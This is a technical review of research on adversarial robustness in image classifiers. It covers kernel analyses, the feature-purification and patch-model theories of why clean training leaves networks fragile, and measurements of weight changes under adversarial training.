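There are two good objections to treating this as a law about images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attacker in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples. In the version above, a typical attacked example is about 150 times more likely to belong to the other class than to its own, so its true class has arguably changed. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because nearly identical images from different classes are too rare to turn up in the test sets. Both papers dispute the claim that robustness must reduce accuracy, but neither objection applies to what adversarial training does to the weights of a linear classifier.

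Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarially training a support vector machine, a common kind of linear classifier, gives the weak measurements a weight of exactly zero. They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, using the 784 pixels as features and letting an attack change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. Adversarial training lowered the sum of absolute weights from 41.1 to 13.7, so the most an attack could reduce the margin fell from 8.2 to 2.7. Accuracy on attacked training images rose from 14% to 76%, while accuracy on unchanged ones fell from 98% to 94%. The robust classifier ignored every pixel whose correlation with the label was below a threshold, while the ordinary one used even very weakly correlated pixels, some of which may be correlated only by chance.

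Tsipras and colleagues then trained a classifier without adversarial training, using only a few of the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. It was more robust than the adversarially trained one. When the features are given, robustness seems to depend only on which ones the classifier is allowed to use.

### How the weak weights shrink

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out what happens to the weights in a single training step. They consider a one-layer model whose loss is $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$, where $g$ is convex and never decreases. With a learning rate of 1, a step on an attacked example changes weight $i$ by

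$$\Delta w_i = g'\cdot\big(y\,x_i-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\big)$$

$g'$ is the slope of the loss at that example, which is large when the model does badly and small when it does well. The strength of the feature, $a_i$, is the average of $y\,x_i$, and we assume the feature's weight is positive. If $g'$ were unrelated to $x_i$, the average step would be $\overline{g'}(a_i-\varepsilon)$, where $\overline{g'}$ is the average slope. But a high value of $y\,x_i$ improves the margin and so tends to lower $g'$, which can only make the average step smaller. The average step is therefore at most $\overline{g'}(a_i-\varepsilon)$, provided that the feature is independent of the others once the label is known. This theorem also covers groups of features, with a weighted average in place of $a_i$.

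In the example with 401 measurements, a weak one has $a_i=0.1$, so under attack its weight shrinks, changing by at most $-0.1\,\overline{g'}$ on average. Under clean training $\varepsilon$ is zero and the bound is $+0.1\,\overline{g'}$, so the weight can grow. The strong measurement has $a_i=0.9$, and its bound under attack is $+0.7\,\overline{g'}$. A weight with the wrong sign shrinks even faster. A weight of exactly zero grows in the right direction whatever the value of $\varepsilon$, but if the feature is weak, the next steps push the weight back, so it is likely to hover near zero.

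This covers one average step in a one-layer model. Chalasani and colleagues expect a similar analysis of deep networks to be quite difficult, so they ran an experiment. For each image or table row, they computed how much each input contributed to the model's output. They used the Gini index to measure how concentrated these contributions were. The index is higher when a few inputs account for most of the output. They compared adversarial training with clean training plus a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. The table gives the increase in the index over plain clean training.

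| Data | Model | Adversarial training | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (tabular) | one layer | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spambase (tabular) | one layer | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| MNIST (digits) | deep | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | deep | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | deep | 0.081 | 0.022 |

In the one-layer models, adversarial training and the penalty do almost the same thing, as expected from the formula for the margin. In the deep networks, the penalty has at most about a quarter of the effect of adversarial training. Chalasani and colleagues infer that the concentration in deep networks need not come from sparse weights. Adversarial training may be changing the features in these networks, although the contributions of single pixels cannot show that directly.

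### Networks whose features stay fixed

Between a linear classifier and a real network there is a useful halfway case. Suppose that training barely moves the weights from their random starting values $w_0$. Then, to a good approximation,

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

This is again a linear classifier, but with one feature for each weight in the network instead of one for each pixel. Each feature is the rate at which the output for image $x$ would rise if that weight increased. The architecture and the random initial weights fix these features before training begins.

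The neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$ is the dot product of two images' lists of features. It is large if a change to the weights that raises the output for one image also raises it for the other. In an infinitely wide network trained with very small steps, the approximation is exact and the kernel never changes, which researchers call lazy training.

The result of lazy training has a formula, which Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used to attack networks:

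$$f_\infty(x)=\Theta(x,X)^\top\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

The formula contains the training images $X$ and their labels $Y$, but not the trained weights. An attacker can therefore use it to compute how the output changes with each pixel, and so construct an adversarial example, before the network is trained. Tsilivis and Kempe tried this on two-layer networks with 1,000 and 10,000 neurons, trained on MNIST and on the cars and airplanes of CIFAR-10. The attacks from the formula closely resembled those computed from the trained networks, and both eventually lowered accuracy to 0%. Networks with different random starting weights had nearly the same weaknesses.

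This is evidence that the flaw does not come from the particular weights a training run happens to produce, because for these networks the architecture and the labelled images are enough to predict it. Clean training could still be the cause, though. The formula describes the result of clean training, so if clean training added the same flaw to the weights every time, the formula would contain it too.

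### Features from the kernel

The formula also gives a concrete version of robust and non-robust features. $\Theta(X,X)$ is a square table with a row and a column for each training image. It has eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and each eigenvector assigns one number to every training image. Tsilivis and Kempe define the $i$-th feature as

$$f^{(i)}(x)=\lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,X)^\top v_i\,(v_i^\top Y)$$

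The last factor measures how well the pattern in $v_i$ agrees with the labels, and the rest extends that pattern to new images. The features sum exactly to the network's output. They are input features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, but here one can compute and attack each feature individually.

There are 10,000 of these features for cars and airplanes. Those with the largest eigenvalues tend to be robust, and they look similar across seven architectures. Ranked by eigenvalue, the fourth feature seems to respond to the picture's main colour and the fifth to horizontal edges. Many others are useful but fragile, and look random to people. Some ranked beyond 8,000 still have accuracies of around 70%. Gradient descent fits the features with large eigenvalues first, so a lazy network learns robust features early and fragile ones later. This may be why Nakkiran's network for black and white images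 was robust after one pass through the data and fragile after many.

Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by robustness and built classifiers from only the most robust ones. This gave some robustness with cars and airplanes, but with the ten digits of MNIST, they could not get useful accuracy without giving up robustness. Keeping only the robust features, which worked for pixels and two digits, therefore fails here, although they kept each feature's original eigenvalue and did not look for better weightings.

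Theoretical results mostly support the same conclusion. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Wang and colleagues that lazily trained networks remain vulnerable, and Allen-Zhu and Li prove that kernel models cannot be robust on the sparse data they study. Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness either. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 result that training for the right length of time can find the most robust weights near the starting point, and a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that training for too long makes the network less robust again.

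Models with fixed features can still be robust for some problems. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) reports that kernel models trained against attacks on the features instead of the inputs show strong robustness to input changes.

### Real networks do change their features

The kernels of networks in practical use change during ordinary training. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) found that larger learning rates align the kernel's leading eigenvectors more closely with the training labels. Researchers can track the change by recomputing the kernel during training. They usually measure the distance between two kernels as one minus their cosine similarity, so the distance is 0 if the kernels differ only in scale.

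Tsilivis and Kempe did this for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Adversarial training moved the kernel further and faster from its starting point than clean training did, but the kernel settled after a few epochs (passes through the data). Under clean training it kept growing until it was orders of magnitude larger. The 20 largest eigenvalues also made up a greater share of the total under adversarial training. They conclude that adversarial training both changes the features and makes the most robust ones count for more.

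The second half of that answer is less secure because it assumes that the top features are the robust ones, which they had shown only for fixed kernels. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, also found that the adversarial kernel has a higher effective rank, meaning that its eigenvalues are spread more evenly. Both results can be true, because the measures treat small eigenvalues differently, but they hardly support a simple account of concentration in the top features.

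Loo and colleagues used a larger network, a ResNet-18, and a limit of 4/255. The kernel nearly reached its final form within about 30 epochs under both kinds of training, but the final forms differed. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) criticizes earlier studies for concentrating on the early stage of adversarial training, and notes that the kernel can also change later.

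To separate the features from their weights, Loo and colleagues trained in two stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, with clean or attacked images, for up to 100 epochs.
2. Freeze its kernel and subtract the output it has learned so far, so that only the features remain. Then train a linear classifier on those features, again with clean or attacked images.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. For comparison, ordinary adversarial training of the whole network gave 81.58% clean and 51.77% robust accuracy.

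| Source of the frozen features | Second stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | clean | 34.11% | 0.00% |
| Random start | adversarial | 10.46% | 6.27% |
| Clean training | clean | 85.06% | 41.41% |
| Clean training | adversarial | 84.85% | 76.15% |
| Adversarial training | clean | 79.65% | 55.46% |
| Adversarial training | adversarial | 81.23% | 57.50% |

Adversarial training on top of the random features does no better than guessing on clean images, which is a problem for theories that treat the kernel at initialization as a model of real networks. Attacks computed from that kernel did not transfer to fully trained networks at all, so the attack that needs no trained weights probably works only on wide, lazily trained networks.

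Features from adversarial training, by contrast, give 55.46% robust accuracy even though the second stage uses only clean images. The robustness must come from the features, so adversarial training changed them.

The rows for clean training are much stranger, because an ordinarily trained network has practically no robust accuracy, yet a new classifier on its final features has 41.41%. Adversarial training of that classifier raises the figure to 76.15%. Taken at face value, this means that clean training ends with good features but weights them badly. Loo and colleagues suggest that the network's output builds up throughout training, and that most of it comes from early, fragile versions of the features because the network has already fitted the data by the time the features are good.

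I would not lean on the 76.15%, a remarkable figure for a method that beats adversarial training of the whole network by 24 points.

Loo and colleagues tested only with PGD, and they acknowledge that this attack is unproven against networks with frozen kernels. A stronger attack might well lower the 41.41% figure, which also varied between runs with a standard deviation of nearly 10 points.

Another of their tests has the same ambiguity. They trained a network adversarially for 10 epochs, then continued training on clean images. With the kernel frozen, robust accuracy was 62.09%. When they let the kernel move, it changed by a distance of only 0.014, but robust accuracy was 44.99%. Either a very small change to the features removes much of their robustness, or PGD works less well on the frozen network.

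Comparing kernels does not depend on any attack. When Loo and colleagues switched a network from clean to adversarial training after 50 epochs, its kernel changed to a new form, but this change was small compared with the one at the start of training. The features from clean training are apparently closer to the robust features than to those at random initialization. Loo and colleagues also generated images to match the top eigenvectors of each kernel. The images look like noise at random initialization, show some edges after clean training, and clearly belong to particular classes after adversarial training.

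Loo and colleagues take these pictures as support for feature purification. The small change in the kernel also fits that account, since Allen-Zhu and Li expect adversarial training to correct features that clean training has mostly learned already. But the kernel combines the effects of all the weights into a single number for each pair of images, so a small change in it could come from a slight correction to every neuron, as purification requires, or from a large change to a few neurons.

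## Why would ordinary training write weaknesses into the weights?

Allen-Zhu and Li derive feature purification from a mathematical model of learning. In the model, the small components that clean training adds to each neuron's weights hardly matter for ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make their effects add up.

### Inputs built from a few patterns

An input in this model is a list of $d$ numbers, made by adding up patterns from a fixed dictionary and then adding noise:

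$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The columns $M_1,\dots,M_d$ of the matrix $M$ are the patterns, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The number $z_j$ is the amount of pattern $j$ in the input, and most of these numbers are zero. Each input contains about $k$ patterns, typically in amounts of about $\pm1/\sqrt{k}$, so its length is about 1 before the noise. Researchers often use sparse models like this for images, text and speech. In an image, a pattern might be a short edge in a particular place.

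The label is $y=\mathrm{sign}(w^\star\cdot z)$, where every entry of $w^\star$ has magnitude about 1. Each pattern that is present adds to the total for one of the two classes, and the label is the class with the larger total.

As a running example, let $d$ be 1,000,000, let $k$ be 145, and let every entry of $w^\star$ be $1$ or $-1$, ignoring constants. An input then contains 145 of the million patterns, each in an amount of about 0.083. The votes mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about $1$ or $-1$.

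The simplest classifier adds up the votes directly, using the weight vector $Mw^\star$. It is always right without noise, but it is fragile. The vector has length $\sqrt d = 1{,}000$, so an input change of length 0.001 in the opposite direction moves the sum by 1, which is enough to flip a typical answer. To make this change, the attacker shifts each of the million patterns by a millionth. Giving weight to every pattern also makes the classifier vulnerable to noise, because it adds up the noise in the 999,855 absent patterns.

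A better classifier ignores any pattern whose amount is too small to be real:

$$f(x)=\sum_j w^\star_j\,(M_j\cdot x)\;\mathbb{1}\big[\,|M_j\cdot x|\ge \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt k}\,\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, the threshold is about 0.042. With this threshold, the attacker can affect the output only through the 145 patterns that are present, and the classifier withstands any change much shorter than $1/\sqrt k$, or 0.083. Allen-Zhu and Li note that no classifier can do better on these data. A ReLU network can approximate this function with neurons that each detect a single pattern, so a robust network exists, but training may not find it.

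### How a neuron settles on one pattern

Their network has two layers. Leaving out a small random term that smooths the activations, its output is

$$f(x)=\sum_i \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-w_i\cdot x-b)\big]$$

Each neuron is a mirrored pair, so it outputs zero when $w_i\cdot x$ lies between $-b$ and $b$. Training adjusts only the weight vectors $w_i$.

The weights start out random, so each neuron contains a little of every pattern. In some neurons, one pattern happens to be slightly stronger than the strongest pattern in a typical neuron. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weight on this pattern grows faster than the weights on the others until it dominates the neuron. They call this winning the lottery ticket. If the network has slightly more than $d$ neurons, every pattern comes to dominate at least one of them.

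All this happens while the network's accuracy is still around 50%. The winning neurons then keep their patterns for the rest of training. The random starting weights alone determine which neuron ends up with which pattern.

### Where the dense mixture comes from

If training stopped changing the neurons at this point, they would be close to the robust solution. But it goes on adding something else.

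When a neuron is active on an example, a gradient step adds a multiple of $y\,x$ to its weights. The multiple, $\ell'$, is larger when the network does badly on that example. To see whether the step moves the weights towards the label direction $Mw^\star$, take the dot product of the two. Since the patterns are perpendicular, $x\cdot Mw^\star$ equals $w^\star\cdot z$ plus noise that roughly averages out, and $y$ is the sign of $w^\star\cdot z$. So the average pull on neuron $i$ is

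$$-\nabla_{w_i}L\cdot Mw^\star\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell'\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{neuron } i \text{ active}]\cdot|w^\star\cdot z|\,\big]\;\ge\;0$$

No term in the average can be negative. Whatever pattern a neuron has learned, clean training keeps pulling it towards the sum of all the patterns' contributions.

The pull is weak because the neuron is rarely active. A neuron that detects pattern $j$ responds only when pattern $j$ is present, which is in about $k/d$ of the examples. It learns about pattern $j$ from all the examples that contain it. But it learns about any other pattern from only a share $k/d$ of the examples that contain that one. The weight on each other pattern therefore ends up about $k/d$ times as large as the weight on its own:

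$$w_i\;\approx\;M_j\;+\;\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\ne j}w^\star_{j'}M_{j'}$$

The first term is the pure pattern and the second is the dense mixture.

Clean training does not remove the mixture, because the mixture does almost no harm on ordinary inputs. Even if every neuron represented exactly one pattern at the start, clean training would still add the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to the local nature of gradient descent, which moves the weights in directions that agree with the label over a small step, whether or not those directions are useful in the finished network.

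### Small in each neuron, large in the output

In the running example, $k/d$ is 0.000145. The whole mixture has a length of 0.145, compared with 1 for the pure pattern, so the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and its pattern is about 0.99.

A natural input changes the neuron's weighted sum by about 0.00015 through the mixture, which is negligible next to the 0.083 from the neuron's own pattern. A change of length 0.1 along the mixture, a tenth as long as a natural input, moves the sum by about 0.0145, which is about a hundred times the natural input's effect through the mixture.

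Even so, 0.0145 is too small to fool a single neuron. But about 145 neurons are active at once, and their mixtures all point the same way, so together they move the output by about 2.1. The natural votes mostly cancel and add up to about 1. The same change would move the output of a network of pure neurons by only about 0.015.

However, an attacker of pure neurons would choose a different change, and a length of 0.1 is slightly more than even the best classifier can withstand. It is fairer to compare the lengths at which each classifier starts to fail. These figures are rough and leave out constants and very small powers of $d$.

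| Classifier | Change that is enough to fool it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with weights $Mw^\star$ | $1/\sqrt d$ | 0.001 |
| Network after clean training | $\sqrt d/k^2$ | 0.048 |
| Network of pure neurons | $1/\sqrt k$ | 0.083 |

By this measure, clean training achieves most of the possible robustness, and removing the mixtures adds a factor of only 1.7. This factor grows very slowly with the size of the problem. With $k=d^{0.36}$, as in the example, it is $d^{0.04}$, which reaches 10 only when $d$ is $10^{25}$. At realistic sizes, the constants left out of the table could easily matter more than this factor. The theory shows that clean training can leave a needless weakness in the weights, but it is poor evidence that this weakness is as large as the one in real networks.

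### What Allen-Zhu and Li prove

They prove three results about training for $k=d^{0.36}$. The symbol $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $d$ grows.

- **Clean training is accurate but fragile.** Its error on ordinary inputs is $o(1)$. But the change $\delta=-\tau\,y\,Mw^\star/\|Mw^\star\|_2$, with $\tau$ a little below $1/\sqrt k$, makes it wrong on a share $1-o(1)$ of inputs. This remains true with unlimited training data and an enormous number of steps, so overfitting is not the cause.
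- **The weights have the form described above.** Each neuron's weight vector is $\sum_{j\in N_i}\alpha_{i,j}w^\star_jM_j+\sum_{j\notin N_i}\beta_{i,j}w^\star_jM_j$. The set $N_i$ contains a few patterns, and for many neurons just one. The coefficients $\beta_{i,j}$ are small and average about $k/d$, up to a small power of $d$. Treating them as all equal is a simplification.
- **Adversarial training repairs the network with a small change.** Starting from the clean weights $w_i$, it reaches weights $w_i'$ with an error of $o(1)$ under attack, for changes slightly shorter than $1/\sqrt k$. The weights barely move: $\sum_i\|w_i-w_i'\|_2^2=o(1)\cdot\sum_i\|w_i\|_2^2$.

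Surprisingly, the last result shows that training against a one-step attack, the fast gradient method, is enough to protect the network from every change of the allowed size. The proof works because, for nearly all inputs, the model network's output changes almost linearly within the limit, so one step finds nearly the worst change. When Mądry and colleagues trained real networks on one-step attacks, they found that the networks did not behave so simply.

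Adversarial training may not leave neurons perfectly pure. The proof allows almost any method of attack, and a weak attack might stop working before training has removed the whole mixture of patterns. With the fast gradient method, the mixture has to lose its effect on the output, but Allen-Zhu and Li do not prove that each neuron's weights end up as a single pattern.

There is a version for $\ell_\infty$ changes too. Clean training fails at a limit of roughly $1/k^2$, while adversarial training withstands roughly $1/k^{1.75}$.

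Their lower bound for kernels also uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm. It concerns models that use the neural tangent kernel of the same network, so their features stay fixed. Call such a model $p(x)$. For a network with at most $d^C$ neurons, there is a constant $c>0$ such that, when $k=d^c$ and the limit is $\tau=1/k^{100}$,

$$\text{robust error of } p\;\ge\;\frac{1-o(1)}{2}$$

So the model does no better than chance under attack, even though the limit on the attack is far smaller than the one the adversarially trained network withstands. This holds for any values of the model's trainable weights, so no training method can avoid it. It also holds for data without noise, which a linear classifier gets right.

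The proof uses a single small change that, for nearly all inputs $z$, pushes $p$ to the same sign at both $z$ and $-z$. These inputs have opposite labels, so at least one answer must be wrong. Low-degree polynomials fail in the same way. Intuitively, these models cannot learn to cut off small signals, whereas a neuron with a well-chosen pattern and threshold can. Robustness in this setting therefore requires a network that changes its features, although the change from clean to robust features is small.

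### Why the same attack would work on another network

The attack in the first theorem uses only the patterns, the voting rule and the label, not the network's weights. Two networks with different random starting weights will assign the patterns to different neurons, but clean training pulls all of those neurons towards the same $Mw^\star$. An attack that works on one network therefore works on the other.

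*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) has a similar result for training inputs that are almost perpendicular. The same small change to the input, which depends only on the training set, works against every two-layer network that gradient descent with infinitely small steps might reach from any starting weights.

These results explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, a single direction can fool every network on nearly every input. But the shared mixture cannot explain Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which rarely fool any network except their target, so real networks must have other weaknesses as well.

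### When fragile features win the race

Yuanzhi Li, one of the two authors of *Feature Purification*, later co-wrote a rather different theory. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, put both robust and non-robust features into the data from the start. An image consists of patches, and each class $y$ has a robust feature $u_y$ and a non-robust feature $v_y$. Every patch contains one or the other, plus noise:

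$$x_p=\alpha\,u_y+\xi_p\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_p=\beta\,v_y+\xi_p$$

The robust feature $u_y$ is strong but appears in few patches, like the ears of a cat, while the non-robust feature $v_y$ is weak but appears in many, like a faint texture. An attacker can erase $v_y$ from a patch and replace it with another class's feature, but cannot erase $u_y$.

The classifier is a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same weight vectors to every patch. During training, a weight vector for class $y$ takes the form

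$$w\approx A\,u_y+B\,v_y+\text{noise}$$

A network can fit the training data using only the robust features or only the fragile ones. How fast $A$ and $B$ grow determines which of these solutions clean training reaches. Early in training, when the activation function is roughly cubic, $A$ grows in proportion to $A^2\sum\alpha^3$ and $B$ in proportion to $B^2\sum\beta^3$, where each sum is over the patches that contain the feature.

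In their simulation, each image has one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so $B$ grows faster, and the squares widen the gap. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss is nearly flat and learning almost stops while $A$ is still small. Li and Li prove that the resulting network is accurate on clean data and almost always wrong under attack.

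Adversarial training from random weights begins in much the same way. The attack takes a single step whose size depends on the gradient, so it is weak while the weights are small. The network therefore learns the fragile features first again, until the attack becomes strong enough to cancel them. The attack's limit in the simulation is 1.2, above the fragile feature's strength of 1, so $B$ stops growing. The robust feature still has a strength of 0.8 under attack, so $A$ keeps growing and eventually overtakes $B$. In the simulation, the change came after about 150 epochs. Before it, clean accuracy was perfect and robust accuracy was zero.

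Li and Li also tracked training on three real image datasets, including CIFAR-10, using test images rebuilt from ordinary and robust networks. With clean training, the networks mainly learned the non-robust features, and adversarial training strengthened the robust ones. These results fit the theory, although the experiments measured the networks' outputs and not their weights.

### When a neuron is nothing but a mixture

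A third theory goes further than purification. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) consider inputs that fall into clusters with perpendicular centres, each cluster belonging to either the positive or the negative class. They prove that clean training makes each neuron's weight vector roughly an average of cluster centres. No single centre dominates, so, unlike in the purification theory, the neuron has no pure pattern that other patterns get mixed into.

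Suppose 100 clusters lie in 10,000 dimensions, each centred at a distance of 100 from the origin. Ignoring constants, a change of length 10 against the average is enough to fool the network, because it weakens the response to all the clusters at once. A network with a separate neuron for each cluster withstands changes of length comparable to 100.

More detailed labels can also remove the fragility here, as adversarial training can. If examples are labelled by cluster instead of just by class, ordinary training learns the centres separately, and the two-class classifier built from that network is as robust as possible. In this setting, the fragility comes from combining gradient descent with labels that don't distinguish between clusters in the same class.

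### Cleaning or replacement?

In both *Feature Purification* and the patch model, a weight vector is the sum of a robust part and a fragile part, but the proportions differ. The fragile part is 0.145 times as long as the robust part in the running example, while it dominates after clean training in the patch model.

The two accounts predict different effects of adversarial training on the weights. If it removes a dense mixture, the neuron's weight vectors before and after training should have a cosine of about 0.99 in the example. In the patch model, clean training gives weights close to $v_y$, while adversarial training gives weights closer to $u_y$. If the robust part ends up five times as long as the fragile part, the cosine between the adversarially trained weights and $v_y$ is about 0.2.

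Allen-Zhu and Li claim that adversarial training neither learns new robust features nor removes existing non-robust ones. The patch model contradicts the first part of this claim. It only partly contradicts the second, because the robust feature outgrows the fragile one, which stops growing but remains. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) contradicts the second part directly, reporting that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features.

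The disagreement arises because clean training needs different features to succeed in the two settings. When noise is strong, the fragile direction in Allen-Zhu and Li's data cannot classify well, so the network still has to learn the pure patterns. In the patch model, the fragile features are enough for near-perfect accuracy, so training does little to make the network learn anything else. Real images are probably somewhere in between, because fragile patterns alone gave accuracy far above guessing but far below ordinary training in the shifted-label experiment.

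### Is the mixture a non-robust feature of the data?

The dense mixture points along $Mw^\star$, and the label is the sign of $w^\star\cdot z$. So the direction that makes the network fragile also predicts the label, which closely resembles the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

By their definition, it is a useful non-robust feature. When $g(x)=Mw^\star\cdot x$ is scaled to have a variance of one, its average agreement with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)]$, is about 0.8 without noise. If the noise is as long as the signal, it is still about 0.56. A change of length 0.01 against the label then lowers it by about 7, so the feature strongly indicates the wrong class. This also meets the stricter definition in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, which requires an attack to make the feature correlate with a different class.

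The wrong-label experiment should work in this model too. Suppose an attacker moves every input along $Mw^\star$ towards the wrong class and labels it as that class. With changes of length 0.05, the attack contributes about 50 to the weighted sum, while the original input contributes only about 1. A simple classifier that compares the average inputs of the two classes will therefore learn $Mw^\star$ with the correct sign, and will classify clean inputs well if there is little noise. Allen-Zhu and Li conjecture that adding dense mixtures to the training data would resemble what Ilyas and colleagues did.

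The accounts therefore agree on the direction of the attack and its correlation with the label, but differ on why the network responds to it. In the Gaussian example of Ilyas and colleagues, the fragile measurement improves accuracy, so a classifier that relies on it less does worse on clean data. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the mixtures contribute only about 2% of the output on a clean input, and the network already gets the same information in a more robust form from its thresholded patterns. A feature that predicts the label by itself can thus add almost nothing to a network that has learned a more robust one.

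One way to tell the explanations apart is to remove the fragile part and see whether clean accuracy falls. If the part is a dense mixture, accuracy should hardly change. Bunzel's comparison showed that real adversarially trained networks do lose accuracy. Purification does not explain that loss, and neither does the patch model, where the robust network is also nearly perfect. The loss fits better with networks no longer using patterns that help accuracy, though a network too small to learn enough robust features could also lose accuracy.

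I think the two accounts describe the same correlation in the data but give different reasons why a network depends on it. The data make the direction predictive, but whether the network needs it to predict well depends on what else the network has learned.

### What the proofs assume

Both *Feature Purification* and the patch model concern two-layer networks, and their proofs assume that only the first layer is trained. The networks in the earlier experiments have many more layers. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) argues that depth may not matter much for purification, because with sparse data a network of any depth is robust as long as its first layer purifies the features.

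Sparsity matters more. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that if every pattern is always present, there is no reason to purify the neurons, because all the patterns together contribute to the loss under attack. They also mention that clean training already gives the best possible robustness on data from well-behaved Gaussian clouds. Their gap between clean and adversarial training holds only for $k$ between $d^{0.3334}$ and $d^{0.3999}$, or about 100 to 251 patterns out of a million. Below that range, their attack on the mixtures needs a larger change than pure neurons can withstand. Above it, their proof for adversarial training no longer works. They acknowledge that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity, and that the fragile part of a real weight vector may have a structure other than density.

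The patch model makes strong assumptions of its own. Each feature is a single fixed direction, perpendicular to all the others, and every patch contains exactly one. The data are constructed with separate robust and non-robust features, so the model cannot show that real images divide this way. Its attacker takes one step, and Li and Li leave PGD and deeper networks to future work.

Allen-Zhu and Li also set the biases by hand. All neurons share one threshold, which rises on a schedule until it is high enough to screen out noise. They say the proof extends to learned biases when the data contain enough noise of a certain kind, but they do not include that version. The hand-set thresholds arguably make the result more striking, because the mixtures build up even when the thresholds are well chosen.

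The claim about small changes depends most on the assumption that adversarial training starts from clean-trained weights, although most practitioners start from random ones. Allen-Zhu and Li chose the clean start because two separately trained networks can do the same job with quite different neurons, which leaves no obvious way to compare them weight by weight. They report that the choice makes little difference to accuracy. A ResNet-34 trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 8/255 reached 46.0% robust accuracy from clean weights and 45.7% from random ones. The weights can still differ, however. Allen-Zhu and Li expect adversarial training from random weights to avoid the mixtures altogether, while in Li and Li's model a network trained this way learns the fragile features first and the robust ones later.

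## What is seen in the weights of adversarially trained networks?

Adversarial training should barely change the direction of each neuron's weight vector if purification is right, but change it a lot if the patch model is right. Allen-Zhu and Li could measure this change because they started adversarial training from weights trained on clean data. Most other researchers have compared separately trained networks, so they could describe only the general character of the weights.

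### The same neuron before and after

Allen-Zhu and Li used CIFAR-10 and two common image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-34. Both are convolutional, so each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer before it, and the layer applies the same weight vector, called a filter, at every position. A first-layer filter in AlexNet covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so one can view its 363 weights as a small colour picture.

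Deeper layers are harder to compare. The weights of layer 20 multiply the activations of layer 19, so if layer 19 changes, the same weights in layer 20 mean something else. The procedure for ResNet-34, which has 31 convolutional layers, avoids this by holding the earlier layers fixed:

1. Train the whole network adversarially for 50 epochs.
2. Choose a layer, freeze all the layers before it, and give that layer and all later ones new random weights.
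3. Train the unfrozen layers on clean images for 50 epochs.
4. Train the same layers adversarially until the network is as accurate as it was after step 1.

Allen-Zhu and Li then computed the absolute cosine between each neuron's weight vectors at different stages. For most neurons, they expect a small cosine (say, below 0.2) between the random starting weights and either trained version, and a large cosine (say, above 0.8) between the clean and the adversarially trained weights. They also expect most neurons to have small cosines with other neurons. They report that AlexNet and ResNet-34 both behave this way. In ResNet-34, robust accuracy rose from 0% after step 3 to more than 42% after step 4.

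Two random directions in 363 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.05, so a real neuron at the 0.8 threshold has clearly kept its main direction. Its cosine is far above the 0.2 in the patch model's example, but also some way below the 0.99 in the purification example. The change is not small, because when two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.8, their difference is 63% as long as either one. By comparison, the dense mixture in the purification example makes up only about 14% of the length.

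The stopping rule in step 4 also matters because, as Allen-Zhu and Li explain, individual neurons may change too much with longer training, and two neurons can even swap positions. So the experiment shows that a moderate change to the weights is enough to make the network robust, but not that the change would stay moderate if adversarial training continued. It would also help to know how far the weights move during equally long extra clean training.

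They also trained the whole ResNet-34 against four attacks. The $\ell_2$ versions add random noise to the images as well.

| Attack limit | Robust accuracy, clean training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training from random weights | Robust accuracy, adversarial training from clean weights | Clean accuracy of the last network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 0.0% | 61.4% | 61.9% | 83.9% |
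| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.0% | 45.7% | 46.0% | 73.7% |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 0.0% | 59.8% | 60.0% | 79.2% |
| $\ell_2$, 1 | 0.0% | 42.3% | 42.2% | 65.5% |

Purification does not explain why robust networks lose clean accuracy, as shown in the last column. The clean-trained network had 93.9% clean accuracy, and adversarial training at 8/255 lowered this by 20 percentage points, even when training started from clean-trained weights.

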